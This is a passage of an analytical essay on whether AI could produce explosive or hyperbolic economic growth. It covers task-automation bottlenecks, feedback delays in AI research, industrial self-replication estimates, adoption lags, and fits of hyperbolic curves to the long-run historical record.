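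Jones and Tonetti compare the fast simulation with the waiting-time formula for a hyperbola. With an exponent of Φ − 1, or 1.06, and initial growth of 4.2%, the formula gives 1/(1.06 × 0.042), which they round to 23 years. Their simulation takes almost 40 years. They attribute the slow explosion to weak links, and note that the formula tracks one quantity while their model tracks two, ideas and capital.

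Weak links have already lowered Φ, so they can't explain much of the remaining gap, but the time that ideas and capital take to build up can. In the formula, higher output immediately raises the growth rate, by 1.06 × 4.2%, or about 4.5% of its own value, in the first year. In the model, some of that output must first be spent on research. Research spending grows by 5.2% a year, including population growth, while ideas become 3% harder to find. The growth rate of ideas therefore rises by 2.2% of its own value, about half as fast as the formula assumes. Capital also takes years to catch up with output.

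The reciprocal of the growth rate starts at 23.8 and falls to 16.4 by 2030 and 10.4 by 2040. It falls by 0.74 a year in the first decade and 0.60 a year in the second, compared with 1.06 a year on a hyperbola with an exponent of 1.06. If it kept falling by 0.60 a year after 2040, it would reach zero in another 17 years, which puts the singularity in 2057.

### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

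Davidson and colleagues reach a more dramatic conclusion about weak links. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's equations allow a rough calculation of how fast that is. If people are equally productive in all the tasks they still do, and the division of income between capital and labour is stable, then:

growth in output per person = human improvement + (rate at which human tasks disappear) / (1 − σ)

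As machines take over tasks, people move into the remaining ones, so each of these weak links gets more labour. Each step of automation has less effect when σ is lower. If people improve by 0.5% a year and σ is 0.3, reaching the three growth marks requires the following speeds.

| Growth per person | Remaining human tasks automated each year | Time for the human share of tasks to halve |
|---|---|---|
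| 4% | 2.4% | 29 years |
| 10% | 6.3% | 11 years |
| 30% | 18% | 4 years |

The historical rate is 1.7%. Growth of 10% would therefore require automation less than four times as fast as in the past, and growth of 30% would require more than ten times the past speed. A steady rate of automation gives only steady growth, so hyperbolic growth requires the rate of automation to keep rising.

Growth can surge even if some tasks always need people. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* makes this point about automation that happens within ten years. If machines took over 95% of the remaining human tasks in a decade, and there were enough machines to do the work, the equation gives a continuous growth rate of about 43% a year during that decade. Growth would then fall back to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

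The same approach can test the six-year scenario. The scenario's early output growth depends on AI labour keeping a constant 3% share of income. Without further automation, that share stays constant only if σ is one. If σ is 0.3, unlimited AI labour in the same 5% of workers' tasks could raise output by only 1.3% in total. As AI labour became abundant, its price would fall so far that its share of income would shrink to almost nothing within about a year.

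AI can keep its share of income only by taking over new tasks. In the simple case where AI is equally good at every task it can do, the ratio of AI tasks to human tasks has to grow at this rate:

(1 − σ) × (growth of AI labour − growth of human labour)

The scenario starts with AI labour growing at about 147% a year. If human labour grows at 1% and bottlenecks are strong (σ = 0.3), the ratio of AI's tasks to people's tasks has to grow at a continuous rate of 102% a year, which multiplies it by 2.8 annually. AI's share of tasks would then have to rise from 5% to 13% after one year, 29% after two, 53% after three and 96% after six.

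In Jones and Tonetti's middle ending, neither side wins this kind of race. Machines take over tasks just fast enough to keep capital's share near 36%, and in the long run the economy behaves as if σ were one, although σ is actually 0.3. Their model is therefore closer to that of Davidson and colleagues than the forecasts suggest, and the two differ mainly in how quickly machines learn to do new tasks.

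### Objections to the use of past automation

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept the logic of weak links but dispute the pace. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) says of an earlier draft that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that a growth economist would have known its components ten years ago. A calibration to more than 40 years of data can't reflect what people have learned about AI in the last three to five years. The research equation may also change if AI helps scientists find and recombine earlier work or choose better experiments. Its parameters determine how quickly ideas accumulate, so even a modest change in them would matter with Φ so close to one.

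Coey also objects to the assumption that a single stock of ideas raises the productivity of machines equally in all tasks, since firms have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks that hold them back. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) supports this indirectly by showing that partial automation makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable, so that workers' income can rise. This also increases the reward for automating those tasks. The objection seems the most serious of Coey's points, because directed research would speed up the part of the process that slows growth in the model. How much it would help depends on whether research can automate the bottleneck tasks, and some may still need people because it can't.

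Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" as a third input beside machines and people. By itself this would change little. Machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task, so a digital worker is just another machine. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, or if firms could copy them much faster than they can build other capital.

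A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor forecasts at least 30% growth by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. It also forecasts robots that do general work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade. The post argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when it moved from programs built for one task to systems whose learning carries over between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of an effect from this change.

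The post describes a later draft with a σ of 0.2, and its author argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. That is true of human labour, but the author also expects new limits after 2030, such as energy. If energy is essential and scarce, σ still determines how much it holds back everything else. Machines can't produce more people, but they can build power plants, so the energy supply can grow with the economy.

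### The economists' replies

In their March draft, Jones and Tonetti partly answered the complaint about historical data by adding a second calibration, in which AI breaks with the past. Even in this calibration, where every machine in the economy improves like computers, growth takes 20 years to approach 10%. They regard the two calibrations as extremes and think reality lies somewhere in between. But critics need not accept the second as an upper limit, because it begins with machines taking over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year, and general-purpose robots by 2030 would imply a far higher rate.

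The other reply is that US growth stayed near 2% while electricity, engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet spread through the economy, even though several of them also automated parts of research. In an essay with the same title as the slides, Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

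That record shows that enormous progress in one input can leave growth unchanged, but it is weaker evidence about AI that also chooses the matrix. Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise growth rates, but he argues that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

Experts' economic forecasts appear to differ mainly because experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by breaking down the differences between forecasts. In contrast, the blogger behind Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to when capable robots will arrive.

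### Bottlenecks within research

Coey's remaining objection is that the model can't represent self-improving AI, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. A separate feedback loop for AI research could run much faster than the economy. But research also consists of tasks, and the weak links among them could slow that loop.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models these weak links within individual fields, such as cancer treatment and software design. In the model, AI's effect on a field depends on what share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones uses the model to measure the "marginal returns to intelligence", the extra research output that comes from making AI more capable.

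Those returns can run out. For example, suppose σ is 0.5, AI takes over tasks that account for half of a field's research costs, and the inputs to the other half stay the same.

| Share of research tasks AI performs | AI's productivity compared with people's | Research output compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 100 times | 1.98 times |
| 50% | unlimited | 2 times |
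| 75% | 10 times | 3.1 times |

Once AI is ten times as productive as people at half of the research tasks, making it infinitely productive at those tasks adds only 10% to research output. Extending it to half of the remaining tasks, where it is also ten times as productive as people, adds about 70%. For example, an AI that designs experiments brilliantly would do little for cancer research if each trial still took years and needed hospital staff. An AI that was somewhat worse at design but could also run the trials would help a great deal.

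In the simplest research equation, with λ at one, these multiples apply directly to a field's rate of progress. If AI became infinitely productive at 90% of software research, measured by cost, progress would be 10 times as fast at a σ of 0.5 and 2.7 times as fast at 0.3. Starting from today's pace of 110% a year, software efficiency would multiply about twentyfold annually even at the lower figure. A field progressing that fast could change beyond recognition in a few years, while the tasks that software doesn't do still limited total output.

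## Adding delays in building, learning and adoption

In the growth equations so far, each improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice, AI companies need months to train a new model, builders need months or years to finish a factory, and firms can take decades to reorganise around a new technology. Such delays can postpone fast growth, lower its peak or remove the singularity, and one effect doesn't imply the others. A three-month delay in AI research rules out a singularity but may postpone very fast progress by only a few months.

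### Bigger rounds and shorter rounds

Ord calls the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle its *generation time*. For a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, this is about a tenth of a second, because the sound must travel back to the microphone before it can be amplified again. The volume rises in steps that are usually too short to notice, whereas in AI research a step can last months or years.

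Progress can accelerate because each round of improvement brings a larger gain or because each round takes less time. Ord shows that larger gains alone cannot produce a singularity. If every round takes a year and squares capability, growth is double-exponential, but capability is still finite at any given date because only a finite number of rounds have happened and each added a finite amount. But if the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example of ever-faster computers, capability passes every finite level within two years, even if each round adds only one unit.

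A singularity therefore requires the lengths of all the rounds to add up to a finite time and the gains to add up to an unlimited amount. If the rounds last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, they shrink too slowly, because their sum has no limit. If the *n*th round lasts 1/*n*^1.01 years, they shrink just fast enough, but the singularity is about a century away.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of improvement can become arbitrarily short. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, and designing a better training process takes months. An AI can redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, so redesigning them would soon stop yielding improvements. Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential and fast if each round improves capability by the same percentage.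 Later it slows as capability approaches some ceiling.

For example, suppose each round improves AI software by 25%, the first round takes six months, and each later one is 10% shorter. If rounds could keep shrinking, the singularity would come in month 60. If no round can take less than a month, the growth rate rises sixfold, from 45% to 268% a year, and stops rising in month 50. The two paths are identical until then, so ten months before the singularity date, no one could tell them apart from data on progress alone, even if the data were perfect. An engineer who knew why a round takes at least a month could.

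Shrinking doubling times are therefore weak evidence of a coming singularity, because doubling times also shrink when each round takes the same amount of time but brings a larger gain than the last. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### What a fixed delay does to the dates

Li and colleagues added a fixed delay to the equation for AI research. The research workforce depends on the AI of some months earlier, because companies need time to deploy improvements, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on the current frontier. With a three-month delay, today's AI determines the workforce for the next three months, so progress over that period is finite. The same is true of every later period, so there is no singularity for any value of *r*, the returns to research.

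If *r* exceeds one, growth is still faster than exponential. In the long run it becomes double-exponential, and the logarithm of capability doubles in this time:

delay × ln 2 / ln *r*

With a three-month delay and an *r* of 1.39, AI's capability relative to the start is squared every 6.4 months once this pattern has set in. AI that is 100 times as capable as at the start becomes 10,000 times as capable as at the start 6.4 months later, and 100 million times as capable after another 6.4 months.

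To see what happens before the long run, suppose software efficiency, *A*, starts at 1 and initially grows at 110% a year, with λ at 1 and β at 0.5. The feedback exponent is 0.5, and without delays the singularity comes after 22 months, as in the earlier table. Now suppose improved software is used in research only after the round that produced it ends. During a round of *T* years, the square root of *A* rises by 0.55 × *T* × (*A* at the start of the round).

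| Years from the start | No delay | Three-month rounds | One-year rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | infinite since month 22 | 53 | 8.2 |
| 3 | – | 190 million | 55 |
| 4 | – | about 10^106 | 1,400 |
| 5 | – | – | 660,000 |

With one-year rounds, progress at first falls behind steady growth of 110% a year, because ideas get harder to find during each round and the workforce can't grow until the round ends. Steady growth would give 3.0 after one year and 9.0 after two. But by the fifth year, software is improving 470-fold a year. The largest numbers in the table are far beyond any plausible limit on software, so in practice software would reach that limit long before the lack of a singularity made a difference.

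Software becomes ten times as efficient after 15 months without delays, 18 months with three-month rounds and 25 months with one-year rounds. It becomes a thousand times as efficient after 21, 29 and 46 months, respectively. In this example, a fixed delay removes the singularity and postpones these milestones by roughly one to three times its length.

Li and colleagues' result holds only if all the feedback is delayed. Suppose instead that research combines two kinds of AI labour in a Cobb–Douglas formula, one that improves immediately and one that improves after a delay. The singularity returns if the first kind's share exceeds 1/*r*, which is 72% when *r* is 1.39 and 50% when *r* is 2. Ord's point about software tools suggests that the real share is lower, but nobody has measured it.

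Checking results also lengthens a round. Li and colleagues mention that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Many came with proofs that a computer can check. Most other sciences lack such a quick test, so their researchers will usually wait longer between finding a result and being able to build on it.

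### How fast industry could copy itself

Machines that build more machines need factories, metals and electricity as well as robots. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast all of these could expand together, using US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder calculates that physical output could double about once a year, at the fastest, if robots and computers did all the work, production methods stayed as they were in 2017 and the economy reinvested everything it made.

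Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the obstacles one at a time. The figures below assume that factories run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency.

| Assumption added | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot labour is free | 85% | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 79% | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 70% | 12 months |
| Buildings take 6 months and equipment 1 month | 59% | 14 months |
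| People consume part of the output | 32% | 26 months |

Binder says the one-year doubling time is in line with other estimates that assume full automation, including a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar.

Delays matter more as growth gets faster. If capital can copy itself at a rate *a*, but each copy takes *D* years to finish, the economy's growth rate *g* satisfies:

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gD*)

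If *a* is 100% a year, a one-year delay cuts growth to 57% a year. If better technology then makes capital ten times as productive, growth only about triples, to 175%. When *a* is very large, growth rises roughly with the logarithm of *a*. Even if technology kept improving without limit as output rose, output would grow double-exponentially and never reach a singularity. A fixed building delay therefore lowers the growth rate and removes the singularity, but growth can still be well above 30% a year.

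Calculations based on a robot's earnings give much shorter times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a $100,000 humanoid robot could pay for itself in less than six months. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that does $30-an-hour work day and night, and calculates that it would pay for itself in six weeks. But the robot can't reproduce that quickly, because building more robots also requires expanding mines, power stations and factories. Its earnings would also fall as robots became plentiful. In Binder's model, the whole economy takes about a year to double.

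*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also cites duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours, and a bacterium that divides in less than ten minutes. These examples show that fast self-replication is physically possible, but they are weak evidence about the next few decades, because nobody knows how to build an industry that works like a bacterium.

### The first doubling takes longest

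Today's economy is poorly suited to copying itself. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output, compared with 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore also simulates the transition, starting from the present mix of industries and keeping consumption at or above its present level. It measures progress by electricity and other utilities, because everything else needs energy and power plants are slow and expensive to build.

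| Scenario | Energy output doubles after | Doubles again after |
|---|---|---|
| Factories keep today's hours | 4.3 years | 1.9 more years |
| Factories run around the clock | 2.4 years | 1.4 more years |
| Around the clock, half-year building delay, half of output invested | 4.3 years | 2.3 more years |

In the last scenario, energy output grows at an average continuous rate of 16% a year during the first doubling and 30% during the second. The second rate is above the threshold of 30% annual growth, which is 26% as a continuous rate. A realistic building delay and a more normal level of consumption postpone the first doubling by about two years. These rates are for physical output, and Binder doesn't convert them into GDP growth because goods that machines make in huge quantities would become very cheap.

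The starting conditions favor fast growth, though, since machines can do every job from the first day and a planner directs investment to wherever it speeds up growth most. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts instead from today's robot industry, run by human managers and workers. It estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months.

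If demand for capable robots surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The scarcest parts are the precision gears in the joints, with current supply enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Wartime production also grew fast after a slow start. Annual growth in US fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold during the Second World War, but synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, despite massive government funding.

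Ten million robots working around the clock could replace about 44 million full-time workers, slightly more than 1% of the world's workforce. Even the optimistic end of Denain and Rivière's range would therefore add little to world growth by 2030. If production then kept doubling every year, it would pass 300 million robots a year by 2035, and the effect would be very large. Their estimates leave out robots that help build robots. Such robots would shorten the later doublings more than the first.

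Chip factories might be slower still. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to make, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and its factory needs a long commissioning period after construction. One reader of the paper objected that doubling the supply of the most advanced chips every year could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could build extra factories to make up for long lead times, but conceded that a chip bottleneck might not show up in the data because chips are counted within a larger industry. The reply is more convincing for the long run than for the first few years, when extra chip factories would need specialised equipment that is itself slow to make.

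### When faster investment costs more

Builders can often finish sooner if someone pays for overtime and rushed deliveries. Economists represent this with *adjustment costs*, which make each new machine more expensive the faster the total stock grows. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the world economy that includes them. In the model, spending on AI research and chips produces more computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. The cost of expanding ordinary capital is:

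cost = new capital + *a* × (new capital)² / (2 × existing capital)

Here *a* is roughly the number of years the economy needs to double its capital without serious extra expense. If *a* is one, doubling the capital stock in a year costs 50% more than the price of the machines, and doubling it in half a year costs twice their price.

If an automated economy has capital worth one year of output, invests half its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, it grows by 45% a year without adjustment costs. With the adjustment-cost parameter *a* at one, it grows by 36%. At much higher rates of investment, these costs mean that spending four times as much only doubles the growth rate.

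Adjustment costs don't remove a singularity, because an economy with enough output can pay to build at any speed. If growth would otherwise be hyperbolic with exponent ε, adjustment costs eventually halve the exponent, which doubles the time from any given growth rate to the singularity. Adjustment costs suit work that more money can always speed up, while a fixed delay better describes the time concrete takes to harden or the 90 days of processing a chip needs.

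GATE has no single growth forecast, because users choose the assumptions, but its default structure fixes the general shape of the growth path. As AI takes over tasks, investment can expand the supply of labour, and the economy approaches the fast, steady growth of self-reproducing machines. How abruptly it gets there depends mainly on how much more computing power it takes to train AI that can do every task than to train AI that can do only the first few.

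Some of GATE's assumptions make growth too fast and others make it too slow. The model assumes a planner who invests in everyone's interest and knows exactly what AI will be able to do. Real investors don't know whether automation will stall, and they receive only part of the benefit of research. GATE has optional settings for both problems, and either one reduces or delays investment. But the model also leaves out AI's contribution to research in other fields, which could keep growth rising after machines had taken over all the work.

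### Why electricity took forty years

Factories can use a new technology for years before it makes them much more productive. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David described how this happened with electricity. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They supplied about half by 1920, and manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the factory around the flow of work.

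Computers followed a similar path. Large firms were using them by the 1960s, yet in 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In the mid-1990s, growth in US output per hour rose from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3%, then fell back after about ten years.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how capable AI is. The history of electricity supports their argument, because better motors would not have helped a factory that kept its old layout. A hospital or bank may likewise have very capable AI for years before changing who can make decisions, how staff check results and who is liable for mistakes.

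How quickly AI is adopted can determine which growth mark an economy reaches. Suppose AI eventually multiplies output by ten, adoption follows an S-shaped curve, and other sources of growth add 2% a year. If adoption takes 30 years to go from 10% to 90%, growth peaks at a continuous rate of about 10% a year. If it takes ten years, the peak is 27%, just past the 30% annual mark, which is about 26% as a continuous rate. For a one-time gain like this, slower adoption spreads the same increase over more years, which lowers the peak.

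Binder expects AI to spread faster than earlier technologies, because firms would adopt it much as they hire skilled workers. A factory owner in 1900 had to work out how to use electric motors, but an AI agent could study a firm, propose a new way of working and carry out much of the change itself. Binder adds that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because many people can use a chatbot at work without their employer reorganising anything.

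A stronger argument is that existing organisations may not need to change. New firms could build automated mines, factories and power plants, and grow much faster than existing firms. In a simplified calculation by Binder, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of GDP a year into a separate automated sector, and in about 12 years if they put in only 0.1%. In this calculation, hospitals, banks and nearly everyone else could refuse to adopt the technology, and that would delay the doubling by about seven years without lowering the long-run growth rate.

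This requires machines that can run the whole chain of production without human help, and governments that let them. Binder accepts that regulation would slow the process but doubts that it could stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would quickly become much richer than its neighbours. Binder also calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast of the whole century, but if the forecast covers only the next ten years, a seven-year delay determines whether the fast growth falls within the period.

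## Comparing 2% growth with the long-run record

Growth of 2% a year is slow compared with the simulations but very fast by historical standards. Between 10,000 BCE and 1000 CE, world output probably grew by about 0.04% a year. Growth accelerated enormously between about 1500 and the 1960s but has since slowed. Some researchers infer that growth has been accelerating all along on a superexponential trend, and that much faster growth should follow, but it is uncertain whether one curve describes the earlier millennia.

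### What the record contains

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assembled estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. These estimates imply the following average growth rates (these and all later rates are continuous).

| Period | World output, per year | Population, per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 0.004% | 15,000 years |
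| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 0.07% | 950 years |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.05% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.10% | 420 years |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.16% | 370 years |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.46% | 130 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 0.41% | 82 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.8% | 1.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–1990 | 3.1% | 1.7% | 22 years |
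| 1990–2019 | 3.4% | 1.3% | 20 years |

Nobody measured output in 5000 BCE, so Roodman multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. The population estimates come mostly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. For income, he assumed a subsistence level of $400 a year in 1990 prices for 10,000 BCE and used the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards. He filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. That assumption sometimes fails. Historians think that European incomes rose after the Black Death, but in Roodman's series average world income falls slightly between 1300 and 1400.

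The atlas's compilers admitted, in a passage quoted in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), that their early figures were hypothetical. Roodman weights the data by published margins of error of 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. If the figure for the year 1 is wrong by up to 75%, growth over the next thousand years could have been anything from slightly below zero to 0.18% a year. We therefore can't tell whether growth sped up or slowed down in that millennium.

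### Population and ideas

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted their hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). According to Roodman, they reasoned that a population grows exponentially only if its members don't affect one another. If two separate groups each grow by 1% a year, their combined population also grows by 1% a year. But people compete for resources, which slows growth, and copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up. If copying has the larger effect, larger populations grow faster.

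The singularity date in von Foerster's 1960 paper, 13 November 2026, has now passed. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the world's population at about 8.3 billion. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, points out that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population, because he expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold numbers down.

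The forecast's fitted curve put the population at roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until the predicted date, when the population would become infinite. In 1974, with 53 years left, the curve implied growth of 1.9% a year. Actual growth was also 1.9% but falling, and from then on it was lower than the curve implied. The population stayed above the curve until about 1995 because it had grown faster than the curve in the 1950s and 1960s. Anyone who tested the predicted date by checking only the size of the population would have seen a good forecast for 20 years after growth had fallen below the curve's rate.

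Michael Kremer offered an economic explanation of the hyperbola in 1993. In his model, more people have more ideas, and better technology gets more food from the same land. Incomes rise above subsistence, so the population grows until incomes fall back to that level. The larger population then has more ideas. If land accounts for a third of income, 1% better technology supports 3% more people. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea and ideas don't get harder to find, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the exponent is one. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated the exponent at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, from a million years of population data ending in 1960.

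Kremer adapted an earlier model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which population and technology also drive each other. Lee's equations give double-exponential growth, which never becomes infinite. Kremer's model has a singularity because he changed the formula, and Ord identified the same problem in models of AI research.

Kremer's result also depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. With the research equation from earlier, the exponent becomes λ − β × land's share of income. Suppose λ is one and land's share is a third. If ideas don't get harder to find, β is zero and the exponent is one. But for the modern United States, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.1, which makes the exponent −0.03, so growth would gradually slow. If land's share were a fifth, the exponent would be 0.38 and growth would be hyperbolic again. Ben Garfinkel similarly finds in *Does Economic History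 Point Toward a Singularity?* that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth with more recent data for a key parameter.

Roodman answers that ideas may have become harder to find only recently, since his fit to the whole record implies roughly constant returns to investment in technology. That is plausible, because a farmer testing a new seed works very differently from a modern laboratory. But this difference also makes it risky to use an exponent estimated from farming societies to forecast an economy that depends on laboratories.

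### A series of exponential phases

The record may instead consist of long periods of steady growth separated by jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998, revised 2000) fitted this kind of history to estimates of output over two million years. In his preferred version, output doubles every 224,000 years in the hunting phase, every 909 years in the farming phase and eventually every 6.3 years in the industrial phase. This version has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for his best hyperbola, in which output becomes infinite in 2004.

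Part of that advantage comes from flexibility. Hanson's phases have eight adjustable numbers for 54 data points, while a hyperbola needs only two or three, so the phases should fit better even if neither description is right.

The two descriptions have very different implications for when growth would speed up. On a hyperbola, growth rises gradually, which gives some warning. With phases, growth can stay at 3% for a century and then jump when some new activity, previously too small to notice, outgrows everything else. Based on only two or three earlier transitions, Hanson suggested that a new phase might begin within a century and that output might then double every few weeks.

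His preferred version has not forecast well so far. If the industrial phase multiplied output as much as earlier phases had, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed when he revised the paper. The same version put the economy in the middle of a slow transition from doubling every 15 years to doubling every 6.3 years, or growth of 11% a year. In Roodman's data, output took 19 years to double after 2000, so growth slowed instead of speeding up.

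### A single curve with random shocks

Roodman returned to a single curve but added random shocks. In his model, the growth rate has a part that rises with output, a small allowance for depreciation, and a shock at every moment, so an early plague can delay later growth. His preferred estimate of the exponent is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

Chance greatly affects the dates in this model. Roodman started simulated histories from the world of 10,000 BCE, and one reached infinite output by 3000 BCE while others had not done so by 5000 CE. In a separate model without randomness, he changed the initial stocks of technology, capital and skills by only 0.3%. Output became infinite around 1800 with the larger stocks, but the economy never escaped poverty with the smaller ones.

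When the model starts from actual output in 2019, its median singularity date is 2047. The 95% confidence range for that median is 16 years either way, which accounts only for uncertainty in the model's fitted parameters. Random shocks would spread the possible dates further, and the equation itself could be wrong. The results also depend on the choice of data.

| Data | Exponent | Median singularity date |
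|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 2019, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same period, annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| 1 million BCE to 2019, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's output estimates, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population only, to 2019 | 0.56 | 2175 |

With data up to 2000, the curve predicted a singularity 31 years away. Adding the next 19 years of data delayed the predicted date by 16 years, leaving it 28 years away in 2019. The date receded almost as fast as time passed, which suggests that growth isn't accelerating as the curve requires.

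Roodman found the same problem when he fitted the model only to the data before each figure and tested how well it forecast that figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated futures, while the four figures since 1990 were unusually low compared with the forecasts. The model predicted too little growth for the industrial revolution and too much for recent decades, when growth was slow and steady. If the shocks were random, as the model assumes, high and low figures would be mixed together instead of coming in runs.

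### Running the curve backwards

For a singularity in 2047, world output would have to have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019, 28 years earlier, according to the waiting-time formula with an exponent of 0.55 (1/(0.55 × 28) ≈ 6.5%). It was actually growing at 3% to 3.5%. At 3%, the formula puts the singularity about 60 years away, around 2080. Roodman's median of 2047 is much earlier because his equation calculates the growth rate from the level of output. The world economy is now so large that, on the historical pattern, it should be growing about twice as fast as it is.

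Using the actual growth rate gives a later date, but it doesn't make the curve fit the past.

| Year | Curve with a singularity in 2047 | Curve that passes through 3% in 2019 | Actual growth of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% before 1870, 2.1% after |
| 1919 | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.8% (1913–1950) |
| 1969 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.9% (1960s) |
| 2019 | 6.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% (2010s) |

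Over these 150 years, the first curve multiplies output by 29 and the second by 10, while actual output rose about 65-fold. Output grew faster than either curve for a century, and its growth has since slowed, so no hyperbola with this exponent can match both the 65-fold rise and today's growth rate.

The mismatch is different for US income per person, the usual source of the 2% figure. A curve with an exponent of 0.55 that reaches 2% in 2019 implies growth of only 0.75% in 1869, 0.95% in 1919 and 1.3% in 1969, and a sixfold rise in income over the 150 years. Actual growth was close to 2% for nearly the whole period. Over 150 years, income would multiply 13 times at Roodman's average since 1820, which is 1.7%, and 20 times at Davidson's average since 1900, which is about 2%. Together, the two averages suggest that growth was slower before 1900, perhaps 1.3%, so it may have accelerated somewhat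 in the nineteenth century.

This comparison tests the claim that 2% is a point on an accelerating trend, since the 2% is also a figure for income per person. It isn't a clean test of Roodman's curve, which he fitted to total world output. He considers the equation less suitable for income per person, because societies invest output, not income per person, in future growth. Total US output gives the claim of an accelerating trend even less support. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, so if income per person grew by 1.7% a year throughout, growth in total output slowed from about 4.6% to 2.4%.

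A hyperbola can still fit the steady growth since 1900 if its exponent is very small. With an exponent of 0.05, growth would have risen from 1.8% in 1900 to 2% in 2019, a change that would be easy to miss amid wars and recessions. Growth would then take another 500 years to reach 4%, and more than 900 to reach 30%. So even if growth since 1900 has been hyperbolic, the feedback is too weak to matter this century unless something strengthens it.

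### Why the trend broke

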